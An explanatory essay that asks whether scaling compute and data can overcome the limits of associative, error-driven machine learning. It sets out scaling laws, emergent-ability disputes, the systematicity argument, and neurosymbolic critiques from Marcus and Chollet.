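# Can more compute overcome the limits of associative machine learning?

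## What associative learning is and what a barrier would be

Associative machine learning is the method behind today's leading AI systems. A program starts with arbitrary numerical settings, makes a prediction, measures how wrong it was, and adjusts the settings slightly so that the same input will give a better output next time. Repeating this over enormous amounts of data has produced systems that write working software and solve olympiad mathematics problems. There are three main positions on whether the method can extend to every human capacity. The first is that more computing power ("compute") and more data will be enough, with the same basic method. The second is that the method lacks a necessary part, such as knowledge of causes or explicit symbols, which engineers would have to add. The third is that no computation of any kind can determine what is relevant to a situation (a difficulty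 philosophers call the frame problem), so neither more compute and data nor added parts will be enough.

### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a program built from simple units in layers. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that strengthens or weakens the signal passing along it. Each unit adds up the signals it receives and passes on a result. Learning means adjusting these weights, which nobody sets by hand.

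A network with a single weight, w, illustrates the procedure. Its output is w times its input. Suppose the training example pairs the input 2 with the correct output 6, and w starts at 1. The output is then 2, which is 4 too low. A loss function measures the error as a single number to be reduced. Here it squares the error, giving 16. The slope of the loss with respect to w is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so raising w slightly will lower the loss. Gradient descent multiplies the slope by a small step size and subtracts the result from w. With a step size of 0.05, w rises to 1.8, the output rises to 3.6, and the loss drops to 5.76. A second step brings w to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07, and further steps take w towards 3. A large network adjusts billions of weights at once in this way, using backpropagation to calculate how changing each weight would affect the loss.

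A large language model (LLM) learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, so the text itself supplies the correct answers. Given the words "the cat jumped on the" (an example from Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, 2024), the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the next word is "table" and the network gave it a probability of 10 percent, the usual loss, the negative logarithm of that probability, is 2.30. Adjusting the network to raise the probability to 12 percent lowers the loss to 2.12. Pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, repeats this over trillions of tokens, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Most leading models are transformers, which use an "attention" mechanism that lets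 each position in a text draw on other positions, more or less strongly depending on their content.

Developers then train the model further by trial and error. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a problem many times, and a program checks each answer, so no one has to supply a worked solution. If the problem is 17 × 24, some attempts end in 408 and some do not, and training makes the steps that led to 408 more likely.

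Test-time compute is the computation a model does while answering, when its weights no longer change. The Safety Report gives the example of a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it drowns. A model that answered immediately said "sugar cube" and then interpreted each line to fit. A reasoning model wrote out three candidates (a pencil, coffee beans, a candle), compared them with the lines, and chose the coffee bean.

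### Where the word "associative" comes from

The idea of associative learning is much older than computers. David Hume held in the eighteenth century that when experience has joined two ideas, one comes to bring the other to mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought* traces this view from Hume to laboratory experiments on animals. Ivan Pavlov paired a bell with meat powder until the bell alone made his dogs salivate. This is classical conditioning, in which an animal learns that one event predicts another. Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes that they could open by lifting a lever, and found that actions with satisfying results became more frequent. Learning from the consequences of actions in this way is called operant conditioning.

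Leon Kamin's experiments of 1969 showed that two things can occur together without an animal learning to associate them, contrary to what early associationists thought. If a rat has already learned that a light predicts a shock, and a sound then always accompanies the light, the rat learns nothing about the sound, even though the sound and the shock always occur together. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained this in 1972 by proposing that learning depends on surprise, so that an association changes in proportion to the difference between what happened and what the animal expected. The rat already expects the shock when it sees the light, so there is no error from which to learn about the sound. Apart from the symbols, this is the same rule that changed w from 1 to 1.8 above.

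Associative machine learning descends directly from research on animal learning. In 1951 Marvin Minsky built one of the first artificial neural network machines in close consultation with the behaviourist B. F. Skinner. It had 40 artificial synapses and simulated rats in a maze, and a reward strengthened whichever connections had just been active. Researchers disagree about whether error correction should still be called associative. Critics such as Jerry Fodor and Randy Gallistel think it gives up the simplicity that made associationism a distinctive theory, while defenders call it a refinement. In the debate over compute, "associative learning" refers to error-correcting learning, which gradually strengthens or weakens links between inputs and outputs in response to error.

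### The systematicity argument

Neural networks came back into fashion in the 1980s under the name connectionism, and critics soon objected to their associationist roots. In 1988 the cognitive scientists Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that connectionism "treats learning as basically a sort of statistical modeling". A network learns to infer A from "A and B" because the premise and conclusion occurred together in its training, or because feedback favoured the pairing. A symbolic program makes the same inference from the form of the sentence, whatever A and B are and however rarely they have appeared in its input.

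Fodor and Pylyshyn's best-known argument is about pairs of thoughts. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. A tourist with a phrase book can memorise the foreign words for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, but no native speaker is in that position. They explained this by arguing that thoughts have parts that keep their meaning when they change places, so a mind that can build one of the two thoughts already has what it needs to build the other. A network doesn't have to work this way. It might have one feature for John as lover and an unrelated one for John as loved. They concluded that the mind, at the level where it represents the world, is not a connectionist network.

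Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that networks can realise virtually any mapping from inputs to outputs, and that a network could serve as the hardware for a symbol-manipulating mind, so their argument is not a proof that networks cannot do something. They asked why minds are always systematic, when a network could as easily be unsystematic. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) distinguishes in its title between systematic behaviour and systematic representation. A system may behave systematically whether or not its internal representations are built from reusable parts.

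The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa replied that symbols do not guarantee systematicity either. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts his argument that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) could have symbols for John, Mary and loving, and represent John's loving Mary, yet be unable to represent Mary's loving John. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) accept that such machines are possible, but answer that someone would have to design them that way deliberately, whereas an ordinary symbolic system is systematic by default. That seems a fair defence, but it is a more modest claim than the original. It concerns what an architecture does by default and leaves open what training can add.

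The evidence on what training adds is mixed. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) observe that LLMs do not show the piecemeal competence that worried Fodor and Pylyshyn. The models combine ideas that are unlikely to have appeared together in training, for example by writing a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes. Griffiths and colleagues also note that a misspelling or a change of capitals can still alter a model's behaviour, and judge the remaining gap with humans "smaller than ever before".

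Goodale and Mascarenhas tested a small transformer that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni presented in 2023 as an answer to the challenge. Lake and Baroni had trained it on miniature languages in which some nonsense words name coloured discs and others are instructions, such as "repeat three times". Goodale and Mascarenhas generated 100 new test strings with the original code. The model got 51 of them right under every assignment of words to colours, 25 wrong under every assignment, and the rest right under only some. Its training included rules for repeating a disc two to eight times, but it could not learn a rule for one repetition or for nine. These are bad failures for a model once described as perfectly systematic, but they are little evidence of what a much larger network learns from most of the written record, because this one is small and was trained on a single artificial task.

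### Rothschild's modest associationism

Fodor and Pylyshyn saw the statistical character of connectionist learning as its weakness. In *The New Associationism*, the philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2026) argues that deep learning (training networks of many layers) has gone a good way towards vindicating this kind of learning. He starts with supervised learning, in which a system sees inputs paired with correct outputs, and finds this seemingly narrow technique at the core of systems that do not resemble it. To make an image generator, engineers add a known amount of random noise to pictures and train a network to predict the noise. The network can then produce a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. Chess is harder to recast as supervised learning, because the only signal is a win or a loss after a long series of moves. Temporal-difference learning gets round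 this by training the network to predict how promising a position is, using its own estimate from a later position as the target.

One gradual, error-driven rule works across language, images and games, which is close to what associationists had always claimed about animals. This success also undercuts the old objection that such a rule is too weak. The philosopher Peter Carruthers wrote in 2002 that there were "principled reasons" why connectionist models could not explain structured thinking. Rothschild quotes this claim and replies that it is no longer plausible.

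The vindication is modest for two reasons. First, the rule works only inside architectures that no associationist imagined. A convolutional network, the classic design for vision, is built to process every small patch of an image in the same way, and a transformer uses attention. Second, Rothschild separates the slow adjustment of weights in training from the fast processing of the trained network, and holds that this processing need not be associative even if the training is. An LLM working through a problem in steps looks more like it is reasoning than responding from conditioning.

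A trained network is not doing any conditioning when it answers, so a proof that conditioning cannot amount to reasoning would not show that the network cannot reason. A critic of associative learning needs an argument about what training can produce. Enthusiasts for compute also face a difficulty, because Rothschild attributes much of the networks' success to the people who found ways to recast problems so that networks could solve them. Networks have not solved every problem. His example, as of June 2026, is that deep networks do not recover Newton's laws from observations of the physical systems that obey them.

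### Three meanings of "barrier"

The claim that associative learning faces a barrier may mean any of three things. A representation barrier exists if no setting of the weights, in a network of any size, would give the system the ability in question. A training barrier exists if suitable weights exist but training does not find them. A resource barrier exists if training would find them, but only with more compute or data than anyone can obtain. Theorists discuss the first two under the names expressivity and learnability. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) describes these as whether a transformer can solve a problem at all and whether standard methods can train one to do so.

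The evidence for a representation barrier is a mathematical proof, which applies only where its assumptions hold. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) checked seven theories of what transformers can do against the behaviour of trained ones. Several of the theories assume that each attention unit attends to exactly one position in the input, which implies that a transformer cannot determine whether a string of digits has more ones than zeros. Real attention averages over many positions, and the small transformers in the study learned the task and handled strings longer than those in their training. Such proofs also tend to cover a single pass through the network, so many of them do not apply to a model that writes out intermediate steps. One working example, or one explicit recipe for the weights, is enough to disprove a claimed representation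 barrier.

However, training may not find the right weights even when theorists have a recipe for them. The standard example is parity, the task of telling whether a string contains an even or an odd number of ones. The string 0110 has two, so it is even, and changing any one digit changes the answer. Theorists have written down transformer weights that compute parity. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) proved that functions this sensitive to single digits occupy zero volume in the space of possible weights, so a random starting point almost surely misses them. Altabaa and colleagues found that transformers trained on parity could not fit even their training examples, which suggests that the problem lies in the search for weights. In their comparison, theoretical predictions that a task is hard were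 right much more often than predictions that a task is easy, largely because predictions of easiness tended to rest on handmade recipes.

Evidence for a training barrier is that networks keep failing as they grow, even though a solution is known. If changing the data or the training procedure makes the same kind of learner succeed, that is evidence against a barrier. The difficulty of parity, for example, depends heavily on the set-up. A model that reads the digits in order and writes "even" or "odd" after each one only has to combine its last answer with the next digit. The theorem applies to networks that must be right on strings of every length, and it rules out even reporting the first digit, so it is a poor guide to what a practical system will get wrong on short inputs.

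The evidence for a cost barrier is the trend in how fast error falls as compute or data grows (the subject of scaling laws), extended to the required level and then priced. Language shows that a high cost isn't always a barrier. Griffiths and colleagues cite estimates that people learn their language from 10 million to 100 million words, while LLMs train on trillions, at least ten thousand times as many. Companies pay for that training because the text exists. For a capacity that has left no such record, obtaining that many examples could be prohibitively expensive.

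Better methods also reduce the amount of experience a system needs. In 2015 a reinforcement learning system needed 38 days' worth of play to reach human level on a single Atari video game. By 2023, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, other systems reached that level on many Atari games with less than two hours of play. These systems still learned by trial and error from rewards, but they used better algorithms. More compute would not have enabled the 2015 system to learn from so little play.

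A failed test alone does not distinguish these cases, and it may not indicate a barrier at all, since the next model may pass. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin make a related complaint about the claim that new abilities will emerge as models grow. No result could count against that claim unless its supporters name the ability and the model size in advance. A single success could refute the opposite claim, that no increase in scale will ever supply some ability, but only if its defenders have said beforehand what counts as the same method with more compute and what counts as a new part.

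## The case that more compute and data are enough

The position starts from the history of AI research. In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, wrote that over seventy years, general methods that make use of computation had proved "ultimately the most effective, and by a large margin". Most computer-chess researchers had tried to program in human knowledge of the game, but in 1997 a machine that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The same happened in Go twenty years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learn from images replaced programs that looked for edges and simple solids.

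Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper, while researchers work as if the amount they had were fixed. If it were fixed, the way to improve a program would be to build in human knowledge. This helps at first, but it later stops helping and can even hinder progress, while search and learning keep improving as computation grows.

This lesson favours general methods over specialised ones, but it does not show that more compute and data are enough. The Go programs combined search with learning, and Sutton accepts convolution as a built-in part of vision networks. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) adds that brute-force search fails even in chess, and that breakthroughs came from more efficient search, such as search guided by learned estimates of how good a position is. Sutton has since criticised LLMs for learning from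 human text instead of from their own experience.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, made the stronger claim in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), a response to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), over a hundred times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. It could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. Branwen's "strong scaling hypothesis" is that once an architecture scales well, "we can simply train ever larger NNs" (neural networks) and more sophisticated behaviour will follow, because such behaviour is the easiest way to fit a large and varied body of data.

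### The scaling laws

The main evidence for this view is a set of measured trends. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens and found that the loss follows power laws, in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always changes the other by a fixed proportion. Doubling the parameters, with enough data, multiplied the loss by 0.95. Ten times more compute, used efficiently, multiplied it by about 0.89. The network's shape had little effect, even when the ratio of its width to its depth varied fortyfold. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trends flattening over more than six powers of ten, though they noted that the trends must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

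Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built this flattening into what became the standard formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss per token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can be certain of the next word. The second term is the penalty for a network of finite size, and the third is the penalty for training it on finite text. A and B set the size of the two penalties, and the exponents a and b set how fast each one shrinks as N or D grows. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the five constants to more than 400 models and reported E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

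Developers use the formula to decide how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and data, since a training run takes roughly 6 × N × D. Kaplan and colleagues had advised using a tenfold increase in compute mostly for size, with a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2 each. Part of the difference arose because Kaplan used one training schedule for every run, which made the shorter runs perform worse than they could have. To test their finding, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better across a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects,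 it scored 67.5 percent, more than 7 points above Gopher.

The published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points by reading their positions and colours off a figure, and fitted the formula again. They obtained E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. Hoffmann's team confirmed the main cause: their fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding in the printed values made the fit worse. The original constants implied that the best ratio was about 70 training tokens per parameter, which contradicted both Hoffmann's other two methods and Chinchilla itself. The corrected constants give about 20, the ratio that Chinchilla used, so the correction left the practical advice intact. In 2026, *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* repeated the analysis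 with a more precise reading of the figure, and found that the uncertainty about how to divide a budget was more than forty times what Hoffmann and colleagues had reported.

With the corrected constants, the formula gives the following losses for a model of Chinchilla's size and for versions with ten times as much of each ingredient (figures rounded).

| Parameters and tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
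|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 700 billion, 1.4 trillion | 0.037 | 0.075 | 1.929 |
| 70 billion, 14 trillion | 0.081 | 0.032 | 1.931 |
| 700 billion, 14 trillion | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |

Using ten times as many parameters divides the size penalty by 10^0.348, or about 2.2, and using ten times as much data divides the data penalty by about 2.3. Neither changes E. The last row uses 100 times as much compute as the first, and its loss is 0.088 lower. The geometric mean of the probability the model assigns to the correct next token rises from 13.9 to 15.2 percent. A perfect predictor would reach 16.2 percent. Parameters and data also cannot replace each other. An infinitely large network trained on the original 1.4 trillion tokens would have a loss of 1.892, slightly worse than the last row.

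These figures are extrapolations, since the largest model used to fit the formula had about 16 billion parameters. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula on training runs larger than those used to fit it. Its predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened, so the general trend is better established than any particular forecast.

### From prediction to understanding

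The case for scaling also depends on the claim that better guesses at the next word should bring understanding. Branwen supports this claim by describing what a model must learn as its error falls. He measures error in bits per character, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A model that knows nothing has an error of 8 bits. Learning how common each letter is lowers this to about 5, and learning to spell lowers it to between 3 and 4. Learning which words tend to occur together, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington", brings it below 3. At about 2 bits, the model has enough grammar to write that Jefferson was President after Washington, though it may still sometimes write the reverse.

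After that, further gains are harder to make. A model that always uses the right pronoun for Janelle saves less than 0.02 bits per character over one that guesses between "he" and "she". The remaining errors are increasingly about the world, such as ice cream that melts in a freezer, or a character who is alive in one sentence and dead ten sentences later. People predicting text have an error of about 0.7 bits per character. Branwen argued in 2020 that the gap between models' error and that figure contained everything they still lacked, including common sense, logic and the ability to follow what other people are thinking.

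Branwen argues that a network can't avoid all this by memorising, because memorising eventually takes up too much room. A table of known sums is smaller than a general method of addition only while the sums are few. The internet contains far too many for a table, so the most compact way to predict them all is eventually to add. The same reasoning should apply to anything that shapes what people write. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin quote Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, who stated the conclusion in 2023: "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality".

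Genewein and colleagues connect this argument to a mathematical ideal, a predictor that considers every explanation a computer could express and gives more weight to shorter ones. No computer can run it, but training a large network on very broad data can be seen as an approximation that improves with scale. Adding planning to such a predictor would, in theory, give a general agent. Genewein and colleagues say these arguments are neither complete nor conclusive. Branwen had a similar reservation about such ideals, because a method that is universal in theory may still need a computer larger than the universe.

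### From average error to a particular ability

The argument from prediction is hard to dispute at the limit, because a system that predicted every text as well as a person does could not keep making mistakes about freezers. But real networks stop short of that limit, and the argument does not determine which errors they will still make. Branwen raised this doubt himself, suggesting that the necessary training might take more text than exists, or that a network might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason.

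The loss is also an average over tokens, so it may barely change when a model gains a rarely used ability. If an ability matters for one token in 10,000, and there turns an even guess between two words into a certainty, it lowers the loss by 0.69/10,000, or about 0.00007. The fall of 0.088 in the table could therefore reflect more than a thousand such abilities. It could also reflect none, if the whole improvement came from slightly better guesses at common words.

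Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, measured how closely a model's average loss is related to its abilities. They trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and gave them 12 tests that ranged from trivia to mathematics problems. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of their size or how long they were trained. This supports the scaling position, because average loss was a good guide to quite different abilities. But the support is limited, because every model had the same training data and nearly the same design. A model trained on other text could reach the same loss with different strengths, and none of the 12 tests was about an ability that the training text barely covers.

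### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Du and colleagues were responding to a dispute about whether abilities grow steadily with scale or appear without warning. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, and the trend in the smaller models wouldn't have predicted it. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, when scores rose sharply. Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 billion to 280 billion did much better.

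In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that such jumps are mostly a product of the scoring. Suppose a test asks for a five-digit answer and gives credit only if every digit is right. If a model's accuracy on each digit rises steadily from 50 to 80 to 95 percent, its score on whole answers goes from 3 to 33 to 77 percent. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin report that the sudden jump in the GPT models' arithmetic ability disappeared when Schaeffer's team counted how many tokens needed correcting instead of marking each answer right or wrong. Schaeffer's team could also produce apparent jumps in vision models by choosing a suitable score.

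Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six of the tasks where they found sudden jumps in score, the loss on the correct answer was already falling in models that still scored near chance. They thought the scoring method did not fully explain the jumps, because it did not account for those on multiple-choice tests or predict the model size at which a jump would occur.

Later experiments found thresholds that better scoring does not remove. Du and colleagues found that scores on MMLU and three other hard tests stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to climb. For MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, they also measured the probability that the model gave to the correct option, which is a smooth measure rather than a right-or-wrong score, and found the same threshold. The improvement after the threshold was gradual rather than sudden. A second smooth measure,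 which scores the probabilities of all the options together, did improve before the threshold, but Du and colleagues argue that this need not mean the model was getting better at the task.

Luck in training is another source of sudden change. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small models that were trained to add numbers and differed only in their random starting points. It tested them on longer sums than those in training. The results fell into two clusters even under a continuous measure of error, so some runs produced a general solution and others did not. If the share of successful runs rises as models grow, comparing one small model with one large one may show a leap. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at the same point.

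The clearest case of a real threshold is mathematical. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can solve at a given level of difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. A larger network does not face this barrier to representing the solution, as the scaling position would lead one to expect.

Schaeffer and his co-authors were right about much of the early evidence, but later results show that scoring doesn't explain all of it. The scaling position is compatible with both gradual progress and thresholds. If progress is gradual, finer measurements should reveal an ability before it is useful. If there is a threshold, a model that shows no progress may still be approaching it, which makes it hard to tell a barrier from a model that is still too small.

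### The position in 2026

When Branwen wrote, scaling meant pretraining larger networks on more text. It now also covers reinforcement learning and test-time compute. According to Genewein and colleagues, later training stages, which often use artificial reinforcement learning tasks and carefully selected data, have begun to use as much compute as pretraining, or more.

The older form of scaling is running out of good human text, and the newer forms help with this problem. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that the text will run out later in the decade. Training models on their own unfiltered output can make them worse. But a model can produce a better answer by working longer on a problem, and developers can then train the next model to give that answer directly. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go this way, using search to improve on its first choice of move and then learning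 from the result. Reinforcement learning in simulated environments also produces new data as developers add compute. It is still unclear whether this will work in areas where a program can't simulate the world or check the result.

Genewein and colleagues do not defend the pure form of the hypothesis. They report fairly broad agreement that pretraining followed by fine-tuning, even with long reasoning and tools, will not reach human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI). By this they mean a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. The missing ingredients they list include a much larger working memory, the ability to keep learning after training, and more reliable decisions in changing situations. Many researchers are working on these within the current approach. Genewein and colleagues think this approach may develop "relatively smoothly towards AGI and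 beyond", mostly by adding components, though they allow that some faults may need bigger changes.

Their answer to the question "Is scaling enough?" concerns what would happen after AGI. If one human-level system existed, running millions or billions of faster copies would plausibly amount to superintelligence, which they define as outperforming large groups of experts at almost everything. The main uncertainty would then be how long resources could keep growing. The argument is good, but it assumes a human-level system, which critics doubt scaling can produce.

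Leaders of the large laboratories are also cautious. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has said that existing techniques might scale up to AGI "with some innovation", and puts the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at about 50 percent. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026), from the AI publication Transformer, reports his view and a change of emphasis from Sutskever, who now calls 2020 to 2025 "the age of scaling" and says the field is back in an age of research, "just with big computers". The article finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. The strongest well-informed position in 2026 is therefore that general learning methods, with some additions and much more compute, will be enough. The dispute depends heavily on how much those additions contribute and whether they count as scaling.

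### Announced walls that fell

Supporters of scaling also point out that larger networks have often done what critics said neural networks never would. One well-documented case is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it in 2020. Its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause, and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. Wei and colleagues report that Google's PaLM later succeeded, even though it also read only from left to right. PaLM's score rose markedly between 62 billion and 540 billion parameters.

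People who were sympathetic to scaling made similar mistakes. Branwen admits he expected the gains to start running out by about 100 billion parameters, well below the size of GPT-3. The essay *larger language models may disappoint you*, written when GPT-3 was new, predicted that bigger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not, and that little would come of their abstract reasoning. That prediction was wrong, since models now solve olympiad problems.

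But past success does not guarantee future success. A trend can continue for a long time before it reaches a limit, and the scaling formula itself has a floor. People also remember failed predictions of a limit more easily than limits that still hold. Wei and colleagues described the tasks that models could not yet do as "prime candidates for future emergence". Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's complaint about untestable predictions applies to this description, because it includes no date or model size.

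Models also overcame these supposed limits for different reasons. Scale was enough for Word in Context. Du and colleagues recall that math word problems had seemed impossible for pretrained models until researchers had the models write out their intermediate steps. Wei and colleagues found that this technique beat ordinary prompting only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters, so the success required both the technique and the scale. The systems that disproved the forecast about abstract reasoning had been trained with reinforcement learning, which GPT-3 had not. Many of these cases therefore support the view that neural networks can improve much further, but they give weaker support to the view that more compute and data alone will be enough.

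This record is still good evidence against the common inference that if today's models fail at something, their successors can never do it. GPT-3's own developers made a cautious version of this inference about their model and were wrong within two years. The record is weaker evidence against critics who argue from how these systems learn, or from what any computation could do, because their arguments don't depend on what the latest models get wrong.

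## The case that current learning methods lack a necessary part

Several prominent AI researchers expect machines to reach human-level intelligence but doubt that larger LLMs will get there. Their objections concern how the systems learn, so a new benchmark record does not directly answer them. The researchers disagree about what is missing. Some want explicit symbols, some want a model of the physical world, and others want a machine that learns by acting or one that learns as much as a person would from the same experience.

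### Symbols and programs

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has made the same objection since 1998. In *Breaking news*, he accepts that neural networks generalise to some degree. He argues that they can handle new cases that fall among their training examples but have considerable trouble with cases beyond them.

In an example like those Marcus used in the 1990s, a network learns to copy four-digit binary numbers, but every number in its training is even, so the last digit is always 0. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the input that passes through it. For the last digit, that input is always 0, so the weight that should carry the digit to the output never changes. The network learns to end every answer with 0, and copies 1111 as 1110. Training it on a million more even numbers wouldn't help. A person who sees 1010 become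 1010 and 0110 become 0110 guesses that the rule is to copy, and a programmer can write this rule with a variable by making the output x for any input x.

The failure depends on the network's design. A convolutional network treats every position alike, so it could learn from the other three digits how to handle the last one. Adding odd numbers to the training data would also fix the failure. Marcus responds to this second fix by arguing that nobody can collect examples of everything, because there will always be outliers. He cites research in which models that handle both images and text needed exponentially more data for steady gains. If each gain of ten percentage points requires ten times as many examples, going from 40 to 90 percent requires 100,000 times as many.

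Marcus would build neurosymbolic systems, in which a network recognises patterns and explicit rules do the reasoning and planning. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus trace the history of this approach and defend it against the slogan "scaling is all you need". In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus describes a Tufts University experiment with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of rings from one peg to another without putting a larger ring on a smaller one. Three rings take 7 moves and ten take 1,023, but one short rule solves every size. Neural networks built to control robots solved small versions but failed as the number of rings grew. The researchers' hybrid used a network for recognition and a symbolic planner for the moves. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, d'Avila Garcez (2025) adds that a system with symbolic knowledge can reuse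 it, and he offers this as an alternative to ever more compute.

Supporters of scaling point out that Marcus published lists of things GPT models got wrong, and that later models soon got most of them right. Scott Alexander made this argument in 2022 in Astral Codex Ten's *somewhat contra marcus on ai scaling*. Marcus granted that later models were more likely to get any given example right, but saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone. His position is hard to test because nobody has defined the boundary of the "training space" for a model trained on most of the public internet, so any success can be counted as a case inside it.

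His comments since September 2026 are mixed. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called OpenAI's new model impressive and its use of symbolic world models vindicating. He said the key question was how robust this ability is, and expected many problems with open-ended tasks. In a November interview, reported in Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026), he said that the conventional software companies now put around their models was just patches and that the field had to start again. Infobae notes in response that the best score on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar games, rose from 0.5 to 81.2 percent in eight months with the same minimal harness. Better patches can't explain that rise. A week later, in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) argued that even if reliability is improving, it may not improve fast enough to justify the money invested. This is a weaker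 claim than his old one because it concerns how fast progress is, not whether it is possible.

François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI tests, also wants AI systems to use symbols, but he starts from a definition of intelligence. In his 2025 textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, he distinguishes intelligence from skill. Engineers who know a task in advance can make a system more skilled at it by adding data or handwritten rules. This is how a machine could beat the world chess champion while researchers learned little about the mind from it. Chollet defines intelligence as a kind of efficiency, measured by how wide a range of new situations a system can handle given its knowledge and experience. If two programs play a new game equally well, but one needed ten practice games and the other needed ten million, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

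Chollet thinks people use two kinds of abstraction. One compares things by overall similarity, as when someone who has seen many beetles recognises roughly what kind a new one is. The other looks for exactly the same structure, as when a programmer notices that two pieces of code do the same job. Fitting a curve to examples works well for the first kind but poorly for the second. A few lines of ordinary code can sort a list of any length, but a network that learns to sort lists of five numbers needs a great deal of data, still makes occasional mistakes, and has to learn again for lists of ten.

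Chollet would add program synthesis, in which a machine searches for a program that reproduces a few examples and then applies it to new cases. The search is difficult because there are so many possible programs. With 20 possible instructions at each step, there are 3.2 million five-step programs and about 10 trillion ten-step programs. Chollet would have a trained network guide the search, as intuition guides a human programmer. If the network could narrow the choice to three instructions at each step, only 59,049 ten-step programs would remain.

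Chollet's main evidence that size does not supply this ability comes from the first ARC-AGI test. Developers scaled up base models (those with pretraining only) about 50,000-fold between 2019 and 2025, yet scores rose only from zero to around 10 percent. The large gains came when models began to use much more compute on each problem. Chollet counts long written reasoning as a form of search, so he can argue that developers added the missing part. Supporters of scaling can reply that the part developed inside an LLM through further training, and that nobody had to build a separate engine for program search. Chollet's textbook also called LLMs "helpless" when faced with anything that had no direct equivalent in their training, but scores on unfamiliar games have since made that claim out of date. Alberto reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that Chollet called the model a "step change" in September 2026.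 Chollet's point about efficiency is harder to answer with a high score, because the score does not measure how much practice went into it.

### A model of the physical world

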